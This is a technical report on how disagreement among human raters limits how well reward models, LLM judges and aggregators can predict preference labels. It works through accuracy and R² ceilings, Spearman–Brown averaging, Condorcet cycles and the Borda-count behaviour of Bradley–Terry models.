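# Rater disagreement as a limit on how well human preferences can be predicted

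## Preference labels, scorers and possible targets

Preference labels are human judgments about which of several AI answers is best, or about how good a single answer is. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these labels because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply. They use some labels to train software that predicts what people will prefer, and others to test it. The people who supply the labels often disagree. When they do, even a flawless predictor will get some labels wrong unless it has information about who is judging, and these errors are easy to mistake for a fault in the predictor.

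### How raters label answers

A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who scores an answer or picks the better of two. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes ratings from rankings. A rating is a mark for one answer, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), while a ranking is a judgment of which of two or more answers to the same request is better. Many developers also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which leaves no room for a tie. Developers often then discard the strength and train only on which answer the rater preferred.

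A choice between two answers shows only which one the rater preferred. If both are wrong, the rater still picks the less bad one, so the chosen answer may be incorrect.

In the public dataset MultiPref, four raters compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, also public, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted those scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. They counted a one-point gap as a slight preference for the higher-scored answer and a gap of two or more as a significant one. Before training, developers commonly take a majority vote, so each pair has one label however many people judged it.

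### Reward models, judges and aggregators

In this report, a "scorer" is any system that predicts raters' labels. The standard example is the reward model, usually an LLM with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on preference labels and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers receive high rewards.

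Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Say A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8. Then exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/1.67 is about 0.60, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 60% of the time. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.8 give the same 60%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

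Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose 100 raters judge the pair, 60 choose A, and all 100 labels go into training. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.673, when A's score exceeds B's by about 0.405, the gap at which the model gives A a 60% probability. At a gap of 2, the average penalty rises to 0.927 because the model gives the 40 votes for B a much lower probability. Now suppose the developers take a majority vote first and train only on the label "A". Under the same formula, the penalty is 0.51 at a gap of 0.4 and 0.13 at a gap of 2, and it keeps falling as the gap grows because the 40 votes for B are no longer in the training data.

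Where raters have given numerical ratings, developers can also train a reward model to predict the rating itself by minimising squared error. Average squared error is smallest when the model predicts the raters' mean, so training pulls its predictions towards that mean.

An LLM judge is an ordinary LLM that scores answers using written instructions, called a rubric. A single judge's scores can be erratic and can shift with small changes in the rubric's wording, so some researchers combine scores from several judges. The rule for combining them, called an aggregator, can be fixed, such as a plain average, or learned from data. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges, each with a rubric for one quality such as truthfulness or clarity, and trained aggregators to predict a rater's judgment from the ten scores.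 The raters were themselves LLMs, playing characters such as a professor or a child.

Researchers grade scorers mainly with two measures. Accuracy is the share of labels the scorer predicts correctly, and suits choices between A and B. R², which suits numerical marks, compares the scorer's squared errors with those from always predicting the overall average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than predicting the average, and a negative value means worse. If always predicting the average gives a mean squared error of 4 and the scorer's is 1, the scorer has removed three quarters of the error and its R² is 0.75.

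### One pair of answers, five outputs

Both measures compare the scorer with a target, the quantity it has to predict. For the pair in the earlier example, 60 of 100 raters prefer A.

| Target | What the scorer must output | How a perfect scorer fares on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater: the label of one person drawn from the 100 | A, as the best single guess | Right 60% of the time |
| Panel majority: the label most of the 100 chose | A | Right every time |
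| Panel mean: the average vote, with A as 1 and B as 0 | 0.6 | Exactly right |
| Distribution: the share of the group behind each label | 60% for A, 40% for B | Exactly right |
| Named rater: the label of one identified person | A for some people, B for others | Right every time, given enough information about each person and steady answers from them |

The top two rows matter most for what follows. The output is "A" in both, but the grade is 60% in one and 100% in the other. A developer can also end up with the random-rater target without choosing it, simply because each item goes to one rater and the test set keeps that rater's answer.

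The majority row is simple because it treats the whole group as the panel. Real panels are small. If a panel has five raters drawn at random from a large group that prefers A 60–40, its majority vote goes to A only about 68% of the time. A scorer that always answers "A" then misses nearly a third of the panel labels, even though most of the group prefers A.

With only two options, the panel mean and the distribution carry the same information. On a five-point scale, different distributions can have the same mean. For example, the mean is 3 both when every rater marks an answer 3 and when half the raters mark it 1 and half mark it 5. Only a scorer trained on the distribution gets different targets for these two cases.

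*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of over 110 papers on the subject, sorts prediction methods in much the same way, by whether they predict a consensus label, an individual rater's label, a group's label or a full distribution of labels. A group target is between the whole panel and a named rater, with the scorer giving one prediction for each group, such as an age band.

### Why raters disagree

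The 60 to 40 split could have come from four sources, and the remedy depends on the source.

Some disagreement between raters comes from stable taste or values. Zhang and colleagues quote a MultiPref request for advice on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. A rater who dislikes long answers will pick the short one, and will probably pick it again a month later.

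Raters can also disagree because a request is underspecified. In HelpSteer2, a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One answer described the server's strengths in the first person, and the other showed a command prompt for the user to type into. Both fit a sensible reading of the request, so raters may disagree about which is better even if they want the same things from a chatbot.

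Raters also give different answers to the same item on different occasions, because they are tired or distracted or have no firm view. Xu and Jurgens report that Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

Finally, some labels are errors, meaning that they contradict the facts or the rater's own standard. For example, a rater who wants correct mathematics may prefer an answer that contains a false claim because they didn't notice the error.

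Rater error and inconsistency overlap. A momentary slip is both, and it will usually disappear if the rater is asked again, but an error that comes from missing knowledge will not. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater without medical expertise who marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false on two separate occasions. Judged only by repeated labels, that rater seems to hold a stable opinion. Persistence is therefore evidence against random inconsistency, but it does not establish a difference in values.

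More context would help most with the underspecified question. If the database user had said what the exercise was for, much of that disagreement would probably disappear. Better instructions, training and fact-checking tools can remove some errors, and shorter shifts or a clearer interface can reduce inconsistency, though probably not to zero. When raters disagree because of stable tastes, developers can raise agreement by telling them all to prefer short answers, for example, but the labels then record how well raters followed the instruction rather than what they like. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

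The evidence is mixed on whether context makes raters agree more. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a translation study in which detailed instructions raised agreement, and work on hate speech in which information about the author's probable race or dialect changed raters' labels. Such changes need not raise agreement, because context can also reveal a difference of opinion that a vague question had hidden.

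Chew and colleagues tried to measure the sources separately. They used 500 items in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled the items with written explanations, and two months later judged the pooled labels and explanations, including their own. When a label counted as an error if it departed from the consensus, items differed from one another much more than raters did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale). When a label counted as an error if the rater later rejected it, raters differed much more than items did (1.19 and 0.05). With only four raters, the figures for differences between raters are rough. Still, the reversal is large, and it came from changing only the definition of an error, since both analyses used the same raters and items.

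### From noise to variation

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) long assumed that every item had one correct "gold" label, which they found by majority vote, and treated the remaining disagreement as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that this assumption fails for much of language. It works for questions like "What is the capital of Italy?" but often fails for ones like "Is this comment toxic?". She proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, and kept "error" for things like attention slips. She thought "disagreement" was the wrong word because it implies that the views cannot all be right. She asked researchers to publish each rater's labels and to stop grading models only against a single answer.

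Plank drew on earlier doubts, including a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty, and the approach that grew out of this work is called perspectivism. Its supporters want datasets and models to preserve differences of opinion. In the same line of work, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that raters differ in how often they use each label and in whom they tend to agree with, which is hard to explain if all the variation comes from ambiguous items. Testing has also begun to change. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a series of shared tasks called Learning with Disagreements now grades models on how closely they match the distribution of labels and how well they predict individual raters' labels.

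The older view had a practical basis, though, because some raters click at random or game the task for pay, and agreement between raters was a simple check on quality. Fleisig and colleagues, who favour perspectivism, concede that it will see limited use until researchers find other ways to screen out bad labels. One option is to include control items on which no reasonable person could disagree. Fleisig and colleagues also note that most perspectivist papers still grade their models against the majority label.

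When a system for scoring AI answers predicts preferences poorly, the cause may be the raters rather than the scorer. Sprejer and colleagues give this explanation for their own system. Their best aggregator reached an R² of 0.578 when predicting the mark of one simulated rater, drawn at random for each answer from a set of 14, and they concluded that "preference diversity rather than aggregation quality primarily constrains performance". They may be right, but the system's ten judges could also have missed things that affected the simulated raters' marks, and the R² alone cannot separate the two explanations. An R² of 0.578 is poor if a perfect scorer could have reached 0.95 on that target, but close to the best possible if it could have reached only 0.60.

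## The highest score any predictor can reach

The ceiling is the best expected score any predictor could reach for a given target, group of raters, input and metric. Someone who knew how the whole group would label every item could calculate it exactly with basic probability. In practice nobody knows this, and estimates from a few raters per item tend to be biased, but the exact calculation defines the quantity they are meant to estimate.

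### The ceiling for ratings

Picture a developer who picks an answer at random, then picks a rater at random from the group and records that rater's mark. Call the mark Y. Call the scorer's input X, which here means the request and the answer but not the rater's name. The marks vary partly because people like some answers more than others, and partly because different raters give the same answer different marks. A standard identity, the law of total variance, separates the two:

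Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

E[Y|X] is the group's average mark for an answer, so Var(E[Y|X]) measures how much these averages differ between answers. E[Var(Y|X)] measures how far raters' marks for a single answer spread around their mean, averaged over all the answers.

Now let the scorer predict any number f(X) it likes. Its mean squared error also splits in two:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y|X)] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

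The term containing f(X) is method error, the part that comes from the scorer's own faults, and it falls to zero if the scorer predicts the group's average every time. The term E[Var(Y|X)] does not contain f(X) at all. When one rater gives an answer 5 and another gives it 3, no single number matches both. Since R² is one minus the scorer's squared error divided by Var(Y), the best possible value is:

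maximum R² = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Suppose a test contains two answers, equally often, and raters mark them from 1 to 10. Half the raters give the first answer a 5 and half give it a 7, while half give the second a 3 and half give it a 5. The averages are 6 and 4, which have a variance of 1, and the marks around each average also have a variance of 1, so the maximum R² is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If the test instead uses a much better answer (marks of 7 and 9) and a much worse one (marks of 1 and 3), the raters still disagree by two points, but the averages are 8 and 2, their variance is 9, and the maximum R² is 9/(9 + 1) = 9/10. A developer can therefore raise the maximum R² by testing on answers that differ more in quality, even if the raters agree no better.

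### The ceiling for choices between two answers

For a choice between A and B, let p be the share of the group that prefers A. Predicting A matches the preference of a randomly chosen member with probability p, and predicting B does so with probability 1−p. Mixing the two predictions at random gives an accuracy between these values. The highest possible accuracy on that pair is therefore the larger share, max(p, 1−p), and the highest possible accuracy on a test set is the average of max(p, 1−p) over its pairs.

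Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) use the same result in terms of errors in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*. The lowest possible error rate, called the Bayes error, is the average of min(p, 1−p). With more than two labels, the scorer should give the most common one, and its unavoidable error is the share of raters who chose any other label (Inoshita, 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*).

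Take three pairs of answers that turn up equally often, with 90%, 30% and 60% of the group preferring A.

| Share preferring A (p) | Best guess | Accuracy of the best guess | Chance that two raters agree | Variance of the labels, p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | B | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 0.733 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

The accuracy ceiling is 0.733. The maximum R² can be calculated by counting A as 1 and B as 0. The average of p over the three pairs is 0.6, so the variance of all the labels together is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The three values of p are 0.3 above, 0.3 below and equal to that average, so their variance is 0.06. The maximum R² is therefore 0.06/0.24, or 0.25.

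So a perfect scorer gets 73% of the labels right and has an R² of 0.25. The accuracy looks better than the R² partly because the two measures have different baselines. Always answering "A" gives 60% accuracy here, while always predicting the average gives an R² of 0. Accuracy also depends only on whether the scorer's prediction is above or below 50%, so a scorer that rates the 0.6 pair at 0.51 loses some R² but no accuracy.

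The gap between metrics can be much wider in real labels. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a set with two possible labels and three annotators per item, in which two annotators agreed 89% of the time on average but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In the three-pair example, two raters would agree 52% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25, the same as the maximum R². With two labels and raters drawn from one group the two quantities are always equal. The figures in *Gold vs. Translation* imply that about 92% of the labels were the same, so a scorer could be right about 92% of the time by never giving the other label, while its R² could not be expected to go much above 0.25. (The estimate of kappa is itself loose, with a confidence interval that includes zero.)

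### Why a scorer can beat the agreement between raters

The true ceiling in the example is 0.733, well above the pairwise agreement of 0.64. Pairwise agreement is how often two randomly chosen raters give the same label, and many researchers have mistaken it for the ceiling.

On the 0.9 pair, a scorer that always answers "A" matches 90% of raters. A second rater from the same group picks A nine times in ten and B one time in ten, so their chance of matching the original rater is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The second rater matches less often than the scorer because raters have to report their own preference, which is sometimes B.

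If a fraction p of the group prefers one of two options, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1−p)². This is a weighted average of p and 1−p, so it can never exceed the larger of them, which is the probability that the best guess is right. The two probabilities are equal only when the group is unanimous or evenly split. The gap is widest when the group splits 75–25, where the best guess is right 75% of the time and two raters agree 62.5% of the time.

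Pairwise agreement is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy ceiling, and it also determines an upper limit. If average agreement is a, the ceiling must lie between a and (1 + √(2a−1))/2. For agreement of 64%, the ceiling is between 64% and about 76%. It is lowest when raters are unanimous on 28% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and highest when they split about 76–24 on every pair. Two datasets with identical agreement can thus have quite different ceilings.

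So a scorer that agrees with raters as often as they agree with each other may still have a good deal of room to improve. One that agrees with them more often is not necessarily a better judge than a person, since always giving the majority answer may be enough to reach that rate.

### The same result for correlations

Researchers who work with ratings often report correlations instead. If two raters' marks correlate at ρ, a predictor of one rater's marks can reach a correlation of up to √ρ, which is higher than ρ whenever ρ is between 0 and 1. For example, if ρ is 0.49, the ceiling is 0.7.

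The derivation treats each mark as the sum of a shared value T, the group's average for that answer, and a personal deviation e. When two raters' deviations are unrelated, all they have in common is T:

correlation between two raters = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)) = ρ

correlation between T and one rater = √(Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))) = √ρ

Comparing two raters involves two sets of deviations from T, while comparing a rater with a perfect predictor involves only one, because the predictor outputs T itself. The highest possible correlation is √ρ, and its square, ρ, is the maximum R² from before. In the three-pair example, ρ is 0.25, so the highest possible correlation is 0.5.

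Brain-imaging researchers routinely use this formula under the name "noise ceiling", with repeated scans in place of raters. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* derives it by assuming that measurement error is independent of the true value. For raters, the deviations must also be independent of each other, and T must be something a scorer could work out from its input. If raters see formatted answers but the scorer gets plain text, raters may agree about layout that the scorer has no access to, which would make √ρ too high.

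The formula also assumes that the raters are roughly interchangeable. Suppose one rater's marks correlate with the shared value at 0.9 and another's at 0.5. Their marks then correlate with each other at 0.45, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.67 for both raters, although their real ceilings are 0.9 and 0.5.

Published results sometimes exceed their supposed ceiling. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* reports this in 176 of 1,012 combinations of task and person. Five people with unusually low agreement between their own scans accounted for 42% of these cases, which suggests that the study had set their ceilings too low. A score can also exceed the ceiling by chance, because the ceiling is an expected score. A perfect scorer tested on 300 labels, 100 from each of the three pairs above, would usually score between 68% and 78%. Ishida and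 colleagues suggest another possible cause, that developers have tuned the model to the test set. Any of these explanations is more likely than a scorer whose expected score is above the true ceiling.

### Where the belief in an agreement ceiling came from

An early version of this limit appears in work on word senses, where a program must decide whether "crane" in a given sentence means a bird or a machine. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) estimated how well such a program could be expected to score. For the lower bound they used a system that ignores the sentence and always picks the word's most common sense, which was right 75% of the time on ambiguous words. For the upper bound they used agreement between human judges. In an experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences containing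 common nouns into piles by meaning, and they agreed only 68% of the time.

That put the upper bound below the lower bound. The two figures came from different words and different tasks, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the result is awkward for anyone who treats agreement as a limit on how well programs can perform. Gale and colleagues treated it as a limit on measurement, arguing that if judges agree so little, it would be hard to show that any system had improved on the baseline. They then asked an easier question, whether two lines of text use a word in the same sense, and reported 96.8% agreement among five judges. This figure is naturally higher than agreement between pairs of judges, because it compares each judge with a majority opinion that the judge helped to form.

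They are right that noisy labels make good and bad systems harder to tell apart. Later authors turned this point about measurement into a claim about the systems themselves. One paper on software requirements described average agreement as setting "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) is the weaker claim that agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

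Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, searched the literature for the origin of the claim and also hired a professional search service. They list six papers that state the claim outright, none of which cites a source for it. The search service then examined around 100 papers for counterexamples. Six of these papers described a total of 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between their annotators. The systems' tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, finding heart attacks in health records and detecting lies in trial recordings. Median agreement for the 20 systems was 0.75 and median performance was 0.836.

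The counterexamples are less clear-cut than the algebra. Most of them compare an F1 score, which combines the share of a system's finds that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Boguslav and Cohen defend this by noting that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. That defence does not cover a two-way choice, such as whether someone is lying or telling the truth. People also detect lies barely better than chance. A lie detector presumably has to match the facts rather than another listener's opinion, so agreement between listeners would not limit its score.

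Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 cases are not flukes, because agreement and performance are strongly correlated across them (0.81). This is weak support, because they kept only systems whose performance exceeded agreement, and such selection produces a correlation by itself. With pairs of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, for example, keeping only those where the second number is larger produces a correlation of 0.5.

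Their conclusion still holds, because it doesn't depend on the 20 systems. Using the same measure for both comparisons removes the problem with kappa, and the gap remains. In the three-pair example, the raters' kappa with each other is 0.25, while a scorer that always gives the more common answer has a kappa of 0.43 with a random rater. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reached the same conclusion by simulation. Richie and colleagues suspect that the belief in this ceiling survived partly because older models were too weak to show it was wrong.

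### Averaging over more raters

So far the target has been one random rater's label. If the developer instead averages the marks of k raters and asks the scorer to predict the average, the ceiling rises. Averaging leaves the differences between answers alone and divides the variance of the personal deviations by k. Dividing the variance between answers by the new total gives:

maximum R² for the mean of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

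This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable an exam becomes with more questions. The table applies it to the three pairs, where ρ is 0.25, and adds the accuracy ceiling for a majority vote.

| Raters per item | Maximum R² for the panel mean | Maximum accuracy for the panel majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.733 |
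| 3 | 0.50 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.837 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.878 |

At this level of agreement between raters, reaching a maximum R² of 0.9 would take 27 raters per item. MultiPref has four and HelpSteer2 has three to five. If their raters agreed no better than this, even a perfect predictor would have an R² well below 1 on the averaged labels.

A reward model's R² can rise with the number of raters even if the model doesn't change. A model that outputs 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 for the three pairs has an R² of 0.25 against single raters and 0.625 against panels of five, but it predicts individual people no better in the second test. Comparing results across papers is therefore risky unless they used the same number of raters.

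The formula assumes that additional raters resemble the existing ones and that their ratings deviate independently from the group's mean. As the panel grows, its average approaches that mean, including any mistake that most of the group makes. If most raters miss the same false claim in an answer, adding raters makes their error easier to predict without correcting it.

### Telling the scorer who is rating

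Suppose instead that the target remains a single label but the scorer also learns whose label it is. Write R for the rater. The ceiling becomes Var(E[Y|X,R]) / Var(Y), and it can't be lower than before, because a scorer is free to ignore the extra input. How much higher it goes depends on why the raters disagree. The spread of labels on a single item has two parts:

E[Var(Y|X)] = E[Var(E[Y|X,R] | X)] + E[Var(Y|X,R)]

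The term E[Var(E[Y|X,R] | X)] is stable disagreement, the differences between raters that would persist if each judged the item again. E[Var(Y|X,R)] is rater inconsistency, the variation in one person's answers to the same item. Knowing who the rater is makes it possible to predict stable disagreement but not inconsistency.

Suppose that every rater has a settled preference on each of the three pairs but, through inattention, reports the opposite one time in ten. Shares of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 would then mean that A is the settled preference of all raters on the first pair, 25% on the second and 62.5% on the third. A scorer given each rater's settled preferences could be right 90% of the time on every pair, while one without information about the rater could average at most 73.3% across the three. Of the total variance of 0.24, differences between pairs account for 0.06, stable disagreement for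 0.09 and inattention for 0.09. Using the settled preferences therefore raises the maximum R² from 0.25 to 0.15/0.24, or 0.625.

If the raters never made mistakes, both ceilings would be 1. If they all had the same 90%, 30% and 60% leanings and chose at random with those probabilities each time, knowing which rater gave a label would not improve the prediction. Labels collected only once per rater fit both cases equally well.

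These ceilings assume a scorer that has learned every rater's tastes. In practice, a rater's name is useless without past labels from that rater, and experiments would have to test whether real models can learn enough about individuals.

A model can also benefit from a rater's habits without being told who the rater is, if the same person or team labelled all the data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) studies models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found 82–88% agreement between specialists, and the researchers had expected this to cap the models' performance, but it did not on one widely used dataset. They attribute this to a single team having labelled the dataset, so a model could learn that team's judgment.

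### What "irreducible" is relative to

The loss that remains at the ceiling, which researchers often call irreducible, is irreducible only for a specified target, group of raters and input. Inoshita defines his ceilings relative to a population of annotators, their guidelines, the context they worked in and the labels available to them. He notes that a model that exceeds a ceiling by using information beyond the text is not a counterexample.

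A predictor can also be graded against a correct answer instead of an opinion. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) does this when nobody observes the correct answer directly, using agreement with human labels to put a lower limit on how often a model is right. If each of the three pairs were two solutions to an arithmetic problem, a scorer could identify the correct solution every time and still agree with random raters at most 73% of the time. Questions of taste may have no such correct answer.

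The highest possible score also depends on which raters are being predicted. Suppose that half of the raters behind the 0.6 pair are programmers, 90% of whom prefer A, and half are beginners, 30% of whom prefer A. For the same two answers, the best guess is right 60% of the time for the whole group, 90% for the programmers and 70% for the beginners.

The aggregators in Sprejer and colleagues' system received ten judges' scores but not the answers themselves. The system therefore has one ceiling for a scorer that reads the answers and another, equal or lower, for any rule that combines the ten scores. If the judges gave identical scores to the 0.3 pair and the 0.6 pair, an aggregator would have to treat them as a single kind of pair on which 45% of raters prefer A. The accuracy ceiling would drop from 0.733 to 0.667 and the maximum R² from 0.25 to about 0.19. Better judges could recover that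 loss but a better aggregator could not, so error that is irreducible for the aggregator can still come from a fault in the system.

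## Why one score per answer may not represent a divided group

The accuracy ceiling in the previous section assumes that a scorer can make a separate prediction for each pair of answers. A reward model can't, because it gives each answer one number and predicts that raters will prefer the answer with the higher number. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, whatever raters think of A and C. A divided group's labels may not fit any such order. If they don't, the reward model falls short of the ceiling even with unlimited data and perfect training. This shortfall counts as method error because a scorer that predicted each pair separately could avoid it, but disagreement between raters causes it.

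### A cycle among three groups

Suppose a request has three answers and the raters fall into three groups of equal size.

| Share of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of the raters prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent. This is called Condorcet's paradox in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences.

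Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A scorer that treats each pair separately can predict all three majority preferences, and it matches a random rater two times in three. Giving each answer one score ranks the answers, and no ranking can make all three predictions. The ranking A, B, C is right 2/3 of the time on A against B and on B against C, but only 1/3 of the time on A against C, so it averages 5/9, or about 56%, which is the best any ranking can do.

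A Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled labels learns even less and predicts 50% for every pair. The three answers have identical win–loss records, so the average penalty is lowest when their scores are equal. That penalty is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a scorer that gives the majority's choice in each pair a two-thirds probability. A larger reward model would also give the three answers equal scores.

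An LLM judge that reads both answers together could be right two thirds of the time, because it doesn't have to give each answer a fixed score. But developers still wouldn't know which answer to train the chatbot to give, since each of the three loses to another by two to one. A scorer given each rater's group could be right every time.

Cycles in a group's preferences require at least three answers to the same request. If a test has only two answers per request, a flexible enough reward model can set the gap between their scores freely, so using one score per answer doesn't limit how well it can predict the group's preferences. Cycles also don't arise when the target is a rating of a single answer, so they cannot explain the R² of 0.578 that Sprejer and colleagues reported.

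### What a Bradley–Terry model learns from pooled labels

One score per answer can produce wrong probabilities even when the group's preferences don't form a cycle. In a Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose 80% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 20% rank them C, B, A. Then 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. A gap of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 80%, but two such gaps add up to 2.77, which corresponds to 94% for A over C. The best compromise gets all three probabilities wrong, with 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 87% for A over C. It still puts the answers in the right order, so accuracy doesn't suffer.

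In other cases the ranking itself can be surprising. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the scorer's input, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed or a momentary lapse. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Here, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited labels, every pair compared equally often, and a model free to give each answer any score.

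If an answer wins more often in the data than the model predicts, raising its score lowers the penalty, so training stops only when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the observed averages.

In the next example, 60% of raters love A and are almost indifferent between B and C. The other 40% mildly prefer B to C and C to A. The second and third columns show utilities, meaning how much an answer is worth to a rater.

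| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B and to C. But B has the highest Borda count because everyone prefers it to C, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If developers removed C from the comparisons, the same model would rank A first.

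Unlike the group with the cycle, this group has a ranking that reaches the accuracy ceiling. The order A, B, C matches a random rater's choice 73% of the time, while the learned order B, A, C matches 67%. The lost accuracy comes from the training objective, which rewards accurate probabilities rather than correct choices. A bigger reward model trained in the same way would not recover that accuracy, because the theorem already allows the model to assign any scores.

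Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the learned order matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition holds. In the example, the distributions differ because raters are far more divided about A than about C. No other method can always recover the order of average utility from comparisons either. If the 60% of raters who value A at 10 valued it at 1.1 instead, every rater would make exactly the same choices, but A's average utility would fall to 0.66, below B's. Numerical marks can supply the missing information if raters use the scale in the same way.

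Whether average utility is the right standard is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Majority feedback trains the chatbot to leave the grants out, which does serious harm to the few users who need them. But Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

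The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If half of A's supporters in the example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would drop to 0.55 and A would come first. A ceiling calculated from those labels would describe what raters reported rather than what they wanted.

The evidence from real labels is less specific than the theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Combining labels made under different instructions can therefore have serious effects. But many ways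 of combining them would give a figure between the two extremes, so the experiment doesn't show that the Borda count was responsible.

### Error that only information about the group can remove

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a result that sounds like the three-group cycle, namely that a single Bradley–Terry model has irreducible error when raters come from different subgroups. They assume K hidden groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry model, and that every group supplies at least a share ρ of the labels on every request. For any reward function, they show that

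average penalty ≥ 2ρK × (variance between the groups' average probabilities) + H

Here H is the penalty that would remain if the scorer knew each rater's group and predicted that group's probability exactly.

The bound as stated can be uninformative because Shen and colleagues average each group's probability over pairs of answers before they take the variance. If the order within a pair is arbitrary, both orders are equally likely, and a group's probabilities of preferring the first answer in each order sum to one. Each group's average is then exactly one half, so the variance is zero. An earlier step in the proof avoids the problem by comparing the groups on each pair separately.

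That step applies to the programmers and beginners of the previous section, two groups of equal size in which 90% of programmers and 30% of beginners prefer A. With two groups and ρ = 1/2, the factor 2ρK is 2. The variance between 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.09, so leaving out the group must add at least 0.18 to the average penalty. The actual increase is slightly larger, at 0.205. The lowest possible average penalty is 0.468 when the scorer is given each rater's group, and 0.673 when it isn't and the best it can do is predict 60% for everyone.

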